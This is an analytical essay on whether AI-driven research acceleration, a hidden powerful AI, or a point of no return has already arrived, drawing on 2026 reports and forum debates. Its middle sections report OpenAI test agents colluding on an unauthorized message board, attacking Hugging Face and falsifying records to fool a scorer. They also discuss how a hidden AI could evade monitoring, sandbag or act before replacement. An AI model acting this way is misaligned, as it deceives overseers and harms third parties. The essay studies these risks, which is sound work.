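Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. When the company asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. When it asked separately about their team's staff, the median answer was 40%.

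Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) mentions a smaller survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. It also repeats OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement could come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, as they may have done. Such a change could also hide some of the improvement, because people tend to give a more capable assistant harder tasks.

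The ideas behind OpenAI's models still come mostly from people. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thinks AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's 2026 models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. He warns that AI could discover a cascade of breakthroughs as soon as 2027.

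Anthropic measures the share of its research that AI leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this as one of three figures that the company wants the public to be able to follow. Anthropic rates AI's role from 0, where it plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

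A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the curve and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Curves like this often flatten near the top because the easiest work is automated first. At OpenAI, for example, the remaining work includes deciding what to study, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced in August.

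In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist and author Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that AI is much less useful for research than its test scores imply. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's figures with what agents managed on real work at the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents could handle, and 41 times as long for Google's. The ratios were over 100 for the timeline in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI research automates itself. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

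Part of the gap probably exists because benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, while research tasks depend on things that colleagues know but nobody wrote down. METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for similar reasons, so Naam's figures don't contradict it. But they do make it harder to conclude that a doubling on the index means a doubling in AI's usefulness for research, which is what a takeoff would need.

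### One speedup or a loop that sustains itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, whether a takeoff has begun depends on how the faster research affects the pace of the next round.

When one gain in research speed leads to another, the feedback factor is the second gain divided by the first. If a new coding agent makes research 10% faster, and the faster research improves the next model enough to add another 5 percentage points, the feedback factor is 0.5. The table shows six rounds of this process for feedback factors of 0.5 and 1.2, with all gains in percentage points of the original speed.

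| Round | Gain (factor 0.5) | Total | Gain (factor 1.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 14.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 99.3 |

With a factor of 0.5, the gains shrink each round and their total never passes 20 points. For any factor f below 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by (1 − f). With a factor of 1.2, each gain is larger than the one before, so research is almost twice as fast after six rounds and keeps speeding up until something else limits it. The first-round gain is the same in both cases, and the second-round gains differ by only 7 points.

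A factor below 1 can still have a large effect. At 0.9, the first 10 points eventually become 100. But the process can't keep accelerating without new outside inputs, such as more computing power or new human ideas.

The factor won't stay constant either. It rises as AI takes on more of the work and falls as the remaining improvements get harder to find. It also falls if some tasks are hard to automate. If AI did half of a research team's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the team would be only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and computing power may become one too.

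METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no sign of any that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version, which TheZvi regrets. METR's *Notes* describe a July 2026 piece in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

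In September 2026, Naam argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is. On the simplest reading, that would put the feedback factor between 0.1 and 0.2. A first gain of 10 points would then grow to 11 to 12.5 points, so the loop would add little to what people and computing power achieve by themselves.

Naam's estimate averages over 2026, so it could be far too low for 2027. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February and a quarter of it in August. METR's finding, published two months after Naam's argument, also makes a factor as low as 0.1 look less likely, provided that METR is right about AI's share of the speedup. But it doesn't show that the factor is above 1, because AI could double the pace of research once by taking over the programming and then be limited by the work it can't do. Naam's request for evidence about the strength of the loop is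 easier to defend than the number Naam puts on it.

A year of scores is too little data to distinguish a one-off speedup from a self-sustaining loop, though in principle the scores could do so. A one-off speedup makes the line on the graph steeper, while a loop makes it bend upwards. Anthropic's recent trend is about 29 points a year on its index, compared with roughly 15 before. If the rate had instead climbed steadily from 15 points a year to 43 over the past twelve months, the total gain would also be 29 points, and the two paths would differ by at most 3.5 points, at the middle of the year. Epoch AI's uncertainty about a single model can be larger than that. Its 90% range for OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, is 5 points wide.

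### How forecasters reacted

METR's report changed many people's forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read it alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also revised their forecasts in November, but the researcher Ege Erdil did not.

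How much people changed their forecasts depended a lot on what they had expected before. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. TheZvi made only minor changes because he had already expected something like a doubling. Six weeks earlier, in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. TheZvi calculates that events are running several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He grants that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

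Someone who thinks the feedback factor is well below 1 can accept METR's figure in full and still expect decades of ordinary progress. For that person, the report shows the size of the first gain, which is the same in the table above whether or not a takeoff follows. Forecasters who shortened their timelines sharply must have also treated the doubling as evidence about later rounds. METR's failure to find bottlenecks is some evidence about those rounds, but it comes from the part of the report that is hardest for outsiders to check.

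### Which tests for "begun" the evidence meets

Economies are still growing at ordinary rates, so Christiano's test of economic output has not been met. The research figures are little help in judging whether people can still change the outcome. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, so at least one company could still interrupt its own work when it wanted to.

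The weak form of the research test requires AI to speed up AI research measurably, and it probably does. METR's estimate, the growth in unaided work at OpenAI and the share of research that Claude leads come from different kinds of data, and it would be odd to see all three if research were no faster. The size of the speedup is much less certain, and the evidence for a doubling comes from one company.

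The strong form requires each generation of AI to speed up work on the next by more than the last one did. Nobody has shown that this is happening yet. Some newspapers use a stricter condition, that an AI builds its successor without significant human involvement, and this clearly isn't met. Claude doesn't work with full autonomy in any area of research that Anthropic measured, and people still supply most of the ideas at OpenAI.

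Anthropic has its own thresholds, and the timing of reports about them bears on whether a takeoff could begin unrecognised. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR wrote that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published its correction on November 5. If the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, the public found out almost four months later, and only because Anthropic had given METR access.

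## Could a powerful AI already exist and be hiding?

Outsiders learned months late how fast Anthropic was moving in 2026, but the company's staff had the figures. In the hidden-AI version of the hypothesis, an AI has large plans of its own and has kept them secret even from the people who built it.

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a survey of a large group of machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", roughly meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2059. A reader commented on the post to ask whether respondents had any way to say that such an AI might already exist. The reader suggested that it might keep quiet because it could gather resources more easily if people didn't know about it.

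The reader had thought this possible since about 2007 because of *Endgame: Singularity*, a 2005 strategy game. The player is a newly created AI that moves between rented computers until it can set up its own data centers. It wins by escaping from Earth. It loses if humanity agrees that it exists, because people can then easily stop it, contrary to the common claim that nobody could do anything about a hidden AI. From about halfway through a winning game, everyone on Earth is wrong about who controls events. The game makes that situation easy to imagine, but it isn't evidence that the situation is likely, because the AI's existence is part of the game's premise.

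Someone who had worked on the survey, not speaking for AI Impacts, replied that it had no specific question about whether a powerful AI already existed and was hiding. Respondents could consider this possibility when they said how long they expected to wait, but the person who replied doubted that many gave it any real weight, and didn't believe that such an AI existed.

In practice, the answers could not have revealed a belief that the AI might already exist. The survey asked some people how many years it would take for the AI's arrival to reach a given probability, and others how probable its arrival was within a given number of years. Believing there was a 3% chance that the AI already existed would barely change someone's answer to the first question, and in an answer to the second, the 3% couldn't be separated from the rest of the total. AI Impacts then fitted each person's answers with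 a gamma distribution, a type of curve that covers only waiting times greater than zero, so the fitted curves gave no probability to the AI having already arrived, whatever the respondent believed.

### Is being close in time enough?

Some of those curves rose steeply within a few years of 2022. The reader argued that if AI could plausibly arrive in the very near future, it must be at least somewhat plausible that it arrived in the recent past.

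This reasoning works only for events that can happen unnoticed. A letter due this week may already be in the mailbox if nobody has checked, but a baby due this week can't have been born without its mother noticing. Applying the reasoning to a powerful AI means assuming that one could arrive unnoticed, which is the point in dispute.

The chance that a powerful AI will arrive soon limits the chance that one has already arrived. Methods and hardware keep improving, so an arrival last year should usually be less likely than one next year. According to another commenter, the median respondent in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, or 1% a year if spread evenly. Someone with that view should have put the chance of an arrival in the previous year at about 1% at most, and lower after allowing for how likely the AI would have been to reveal itself by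 then. A forecaster who now gives a 10% chance of arrival in 2027 could give 2026 up to 10%, so the reader's argument is stronger today than when it was made.

However, the claim that an AI was already hiding in 2022 now looks less plausible. It would have been hiding for more than four years while companies built several generations of much stronger models.

The reader expected something less dramatic than the game. The reader would have been surprised if AI had arrived in a single step that started and finished within one year, but not if something years old turned out to have recently become much more "awake and agentive". In that case, the AI would have no clear moment of arrival to hide. A company could train a model, use it every day and keep improving it without anyone noticing which version first became able to hide a plan. This fits how companies now develop AI much better than a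 secret machine in a basement does.

### Who would have to keep quiet?

Another commenter objected that the developers would probably know and would have to take part in the cover-up. Rival laboratories would also find the same method within a few years by building on the same published research, unless something stopped them. Only a superintelligent AI could keep up a deception on that scale, and such an AI could deceive people about much more than computer science, even about which century they live in.

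The commenter could think of one reason for a permanent cover-up: our world could be a simulation run to learn what humanity wants. In that case, the AI would have been built in some other history, not at any date in ours.

I find this persuasive against a secret that lasts for years, but not against one that lasts for months.

If the nearest rival is six months behind, an AI can stay hidden for three months without interfering with anyone's research. Even after the rival builds a similar AI, the secret might last, because the second AI could hide as well. But each new AI could make a mistake that reveals the secret. If each of five AIs had an 80% chance of staying hidden for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would stay hidden would be about 33%.

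A third commenter found a hidden AI implausible because the AI industry is "much too open", an objection that was stronger in 2022. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats reports that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones and some show signs of concealing their reasoning. In November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote to the prime minister about the same lack of openness. According to Inc. Russia, they wrote that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some, so governments and independent researchers risk learning late what AI can do.

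A model that the public can't use isn't hidden in the relevant sense if a company's employees work with it every day. For a powerful AI to be hidden, those employees must either stay silent or fail to understand how powerful it is.

A writer in another forum thread argued that both could happen. Suppose a researcher codes up an idea, the tests pass, and the scores go up. Nobody can tell yet whether the result is the next game-playing program or something far more important. If the researcher announces a superintelligence, few people will believe it, and if the announcement includes details, someone else may build one first. The company renting out the computers wouldn't notice either, because customers often spend $20,000 on AI projects.

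Another commenter in the thread gave an example of how little such companies see. Google had lent the commenter and a colleague many specialised AI chips for free. They were training an unusual model that needed more memory than the chips had, so they ran it on the ordinary processors attached to the chips. Google's staff were mystified to see the chips reserved but apparently idle.

The idea of a lone researcher with $20,000 was already outdated when the thread appeared. Another participant pointed out that the largest advances had come from teams that spent millions of dollars and knew their work was important. Such teams are harder to keep quiet, but they can still misjudge what they have built. In 2026, OpenAI had trouble even passing on what some of its staff had seen.

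### What OpenAI missed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

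OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The dates of the attack come from Hugging Face, as reported by Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board |
| July 4 | Heavy activity by agents knocks out an internal system; repairs happen to erase the board |
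| July 8 | Agents set up a new board |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Someone at OpenAI saw part of the agents' activity after about two weeks, but the people who dealt with the July outage didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI took ten weeks from the first message to understand what had happened. Hugging Face was much quicker. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that the company's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. But when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it still didn't know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026).

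The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can work together against their developer's intentions for days, and communicate for weeks, before the developer understands what they are doing. This greatly weakens the objection that developers would know if a powerful AI were hiding.

The attack gives less support to the idea of an AI with large plans of its own. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated program would score their test, so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood how the scoring worked, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores. They were also conspicuous. They knocked out a system that their own message board depended on, and most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed.

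The agents did try to conceal some of their actions. METR found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the records it examined. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people, and they wrote openly about their plans in their chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring of that text for these tests, but it believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

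An AI that was hiding from people would be more careful about what it wrote. METR can't rule out that it missed better-hidden falsifications, partly because it had to use AI agents to read most of the material, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

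Public cases are also a biased sample, because people only learn about concealment that failed. But if AI systems gradually get better at hiding, clumsy attempts should come before skilled ones, and some of the clumsy ones should become public. The lack of a case on this scale before 2026 is a reason to doubt that any AI was hiding skilfully in 2022. Now that there has been one, it is more plausible that a later AI could hide more carefully, although the incident also led OpenAI to watch its agents more closely.

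### What would a hidden AI need?

An AI doing anything substantial in secret would need computing power. If it rented this from an outside company, there would be accounts and payments. If it used its developer's computers, there would be usage that no employee could explain, though this might be hard to spot. A hidden AI that used $2,400 of computing a day, as much as OpenAI's median researcher, would look like one more researcher. A large operation would be more visible. For comparison, METR's team used about $400,000 of computing in six days just to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done.

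An AI that operated outside its developer's computers would also need money. In *Maybe the Singularity is Already Here*, mtaylor imagines AIs that behave like companies and accumulate resources without waiting for government permission. Such AIs would have to sell something, hold the proceeds and pay suppliers. Each step would leave records with somebody else, although to a bank the AI might look like an ordinary profitable online business.

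Secrecy takes work that can leave traces. When OpenAI's agents falsified records, the same records showed their preparations. A hidden AI would also have to hide the traces of its cover-up, including those in records it doesn't control, such as a victim's. Hugging Face, for example, could detect the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

*Can AI Go Rogue?* (SuanNi) summarizes an earlier METR study, which found that AI agents could secretly start small operations of their own but that these would not survive a thorough investigation. The events of July fit that finding fairly well, except that OpenAI took a long time to start investigating.

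An AI could avoid nearly all of these costs by doing nothing unusual. It could answer questions and write code as its developer expects, on computers that the developer pays for, and wait. Evidence would then have to come from testing the model itself, for example to see whether it deliberately does worse than it can. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI had found models able to do this when told to, but had no evidence that any had done it, or copied themselves, spontaneously. This is less reassuring now than it was in December 2025, because agents falsified records the following summer without anyone telling them to.

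Waiting is also risky for a hidden AI, because companies replace their models every few months. If it waits too long, it may lose its access to computers or be replaced by a model with different aims. To avoid this, it would have to act before then, which would leave traces, or influence the next model's training, which the developer might detect.

### When a hypothesis predicts no traces

mtaylor writes that if the singularity has happened, "there’s no reason to expect us to know." Taken literally, this protects the idea from every possible objection, but it also means that nothing can count in its favour.

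Suppose a neighbour says that a burglar broke into your house last night, took nothing and locked the door on the way out. You check and find the door locked, but it would be locked whether or not there had been a burglar, so the locked door gives you no reason to believe the story.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis only if the ratio is above 1. If a world with a hidden AI would look exactly like a world without one, the ratio is 1 for every observation, and a person who thought the probability of a hidden AI was 1% should still think so after reading about the attack on Hugging Face.

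Few people who worry about a hidden AI hold a version as strict as this. Most think it would come from an ordinary AI company, which should then also have similar, capable models that the public knows about. On this version, rapid progress in public models, or a case of agents secretly working together, is somewhat more likely if a hidden AI exists, so either can raise the probability of one a little. Evidence can also lower that probability. If auditors with full access to a company's computers accounted for all the computing power and found no falsified records, the probability that a hidden AI was actively operating there should fall.

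If a person responds to such an audit, and to every other failed search, by deciding that the AI must be better at hiding than anyone thought, they end up with the strict version, in which the attack on Hugging Face can't count as evidence either.

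## Could the chance to change course already have passed?

Finding a hidden AI would help only if people could still do something about it. In the point-of-no-return version of the hypothesis, people have already lost most of their ability to change the course of AI development, whether or not any AI is hiding.

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people should try to forecast this loss. For anyone trying to reduce the risk, the day that matters is the one when they can no longer reduce it by much. That day could come years before AIs gain political control of the world, which is what most people picture as an AI takeover. The philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point about catastrophes in general. The effects of climate change, for instance, arrive long after the emissions that cause them, so Ord advises focusing on the time when people can still act.

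In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company keeps a superhuman AI confined because nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend). Rivals are about to build their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. Once they release theirs, only another, equally unsafe AI will be strong enough to oppose it. The AI conquest might take years, but nobody could prevent it.

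In another example, the AI is much weaker, but many limited systems have spread through the economy and are starting to drive a slow takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than methods for making them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow them down. People who worry about AI wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition.

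In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects will never take the risk seriously. Or the people working to reduce the risk have split up or become worse at finding the truth.

### Hard and soft points of no return

A later essay on an internet forum distinguished two points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are capable enough to prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their own romantic lives depend on them. The essay's writer thinks the soft point will probably come first and is about as hard to reverse.

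Nothing public suggests the hard point has passed. When OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, no AI prevented the pause. But one commenter on the essay thought the soft point had "clearly already occurred".

Another commenter brought up GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model that many users had grown attached to. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 but restored it within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their work to newer models. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. Users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT on February 13.

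Users' attachment delayed the shutdown by six months but did not prevent it, which is weak evidence that the soft point has not passed. It is weak because OpenAI was replacing one model with another, rather than asking ChatGPT's users to give up AI altogether.

The commenter who mentioned GPT-4o would instead put the point of no return at the moment when even the people in charge can no longer find out that an AI is misaligned, or can no longer act on what they find. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, this moment comes when the developers clear their most advanced AI of suspicion.

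Political will can also come back. The essay's writer had described the soft point more strictly as the moment when people could still turn AI off in theory, but too little geopolitical will remained to do it. A critic questioned whether this is a point of no return, since political will rises and falls. The critic suggested that China's leader might order a secret study of how to stop superintelligence and then act on it. Mass unemployment might also bring an anti-AI party to power, although the critic admitted that the four years between elections is a very long time at AI's current pace. The writer answered that the soft point is more permanent than this, and comes when AI has captured so many institutions that no independent will to govern is left.

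This answer keeps the term usable, but it makes it much harder to defend the claim that the soft point has clearly passed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similarly high bar for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI isn't enough, since people also depend on electricity and still regulate the companies that supply it.

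### Losing influence by degrees

Another critic objected that there is no single point of no return, because whether it is too late depends on what people can do about the problem. Suppose somebody drops a ball, which speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second, and only a net can stop it. If the net can hold a ball moving at up to 19.6 metres per second, it is too late after two seconds, but if it can handle twice that speed, it is too late after four. So it makes no sense to decide how strong a net to buy based on when it becomes too late, because that time depends on the net's strength.

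In this critic's view, people who are pessimistic about AI should think that most of the loss has already happened. They lost some influence when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Another commenter suggested that if nobody can make AI safe, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer.

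Kokotajlo replied that the definition measures influence against what people have now, so the point comes when people lose most of what they still have. This excludes 1837. But it also means that the point can never have already passed, because people always have all of their current influence. To ask whether it has passed, one has to measure from a fixed starting date. Kokotajlo's essay allows for this, since it ends by noting that a gradual loss of control may have begun years ago and still be going on.

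For example, suppose that people's influence over AI starts at 100 units and falls by a tenth each year. These figures are invented.

| Year | Influence left | Lost during that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 47.8 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 3.9 |
| 22 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 44 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

No single year marks the loss of the chance to change course. If the chance has passed once more than half of the original influence is gone, it passes in year 7. If the threshold is more than nine tenths, it passes in year 22. If people measure from the influence they have left today, as Kokotajlo does, they are always about six and a half years from losing half of it.

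A more useful question is what people can still do. Suppose a worldwide treaty to limit AI takes 80 units of influence, a strict national law takes 40, and compulsory audits take 10. As people's influence declines, the treaty is out of reach from year 3, the law from year 9, and the audits from year 22. In year 12, someone who has given up on a law and someone campaigning for audits could both be right.

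The example leaves out knowledge. Another commenter pointed out that people are now trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and that they will know more later. If useful knowledge grew by a fifth each year while influence fell by a tenth, and results depended on the product of the two, people could achieve 8% more each year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Greater knowledge would no longer make up for lost influence once influence fell below the minimum that any useful action needs.

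### When institutions stop needing people

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) proposed that people's influence could fall steadily without any hostile AI, through a mechanism they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they can't operate without taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers. Because these people can strike, resign or refuse to cooperate, those in charge have a practical reason to keep them reasonably content.

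If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, competition pushes all organizations to replace people with it. Suppose that taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, and that AI reduces this to 5%. A general strike would then threaten much less of the budget. Elections may continue, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, a movement that told its followers to stop working or having children tended to die out, so the ideas that lasted were mostly ones that kept people alive and productive. If AI does the work and produces most of what people read and watch, an idea can more easily last even if its followers stop working or having children. Changes in the economy, culture and government can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby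 for laws that make replacing workers easier.

The main published criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if AIs earn wages, governments can tax them. AIs might produce most culture, but people with money would still choose what to buy. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose control if they have honest AI advisers to warn them.

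Davidson therefore thinks that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A gradual process would also give people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help.

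Kulveit answered that owning something is useful only if the state enforces property rights, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this history. The commenter thought the history of the monarchy looked more like a violent AI takeover, followed by surrenders elsewhere, than like a gradual one.

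Davidson and Kulveit mainly disagree about the people at the top. Their dispute matters less for everybody else, because Davidson agrees that economic power could become very concentrated. Ordinary citizens could lose the chance to change course even if a few executives and heads of government kept it.

Most of this has barely begun. US unemployment is still low, so employers clearly still need workers, and governments need the taxes that workers pay. One of Kulveit's co-authors argues that the process is already visible in the race between AI companies, where short-term competition overrides interests they all share. The race is a fair example of competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that institutions have stopped needing people.

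Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such scenarios unlikely for a different reason. They include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback, such as meaningful opposition, that would slow a society's slide towards catastrophe. People act on what they expect, as when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause more upheaval than the AI itself. Expectations could also weaken opposition, since people who believe it is too late have little reason to resist.

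### Signs from 2026

Opposition appeared in 2026, some of it from AI companies. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman and Musk agreed. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made a similar call in June and Altman in July. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also petitioned the US government to help set a deliberate pace for automated AI development.

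The people with the most money at stake in AI asked for a slowdown and the president refused, which is almost the reverse of Kokotajlo's example in which AI's profits turn politics against one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them.

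The executives were asking for less than a halt, though. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping the training of models. The article also lists several obstacles: the companies are fierce rivals, Chinese firms compete with all of them, antitrust law may forbid them to coordinate, and investors expect growth. In October, Anthropic was also circulating a draft law to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the bill could make it legally harder than it already is to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

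In June 2026 the Trump administration cited security concerns and made Anthropic temporarily stop offering its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outside the United States, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAIやAnthropicトップが異例の「AI減速」支持 トランプ氏は拒否、中国との競争を優先* (2026). The government's success in restricting a leading AI company counts strongly against the claim that nobody can intervene any more. But the order restricted sales rather than research, and Anthropic went on training new models.

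The government has asked for less since then. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board reviews. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats it as a move towards lighter regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether they kept at least that promise.

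Congress has moved from general statements to detailed bills, but none of the major ones has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut it down, which bears directly on the hard point of no return. Eleven other AI bills cleared a House committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

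*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December there were three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a minimum of human oversight. In effect, the agency could ban fully automated AI research. So far the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

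Public opinion would support more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties agree, which is some evidence against Kokotajlo's example of a public too tribal to take AI risk seriously.

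A slowdown in the United States or China might not last unless the other country slowed down too. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China's account emphasized keeping AI under human control. Both governments are willing to discuss AI, but the talks produced no public commitment that would slow either country down.

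The evidence from 2026 fits a world where governments can still change course but have seldom done so, and they may not act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in December 2026, they would not apply until mid-2028, though the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately.

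## How can the probability be modelled as it changes over time?

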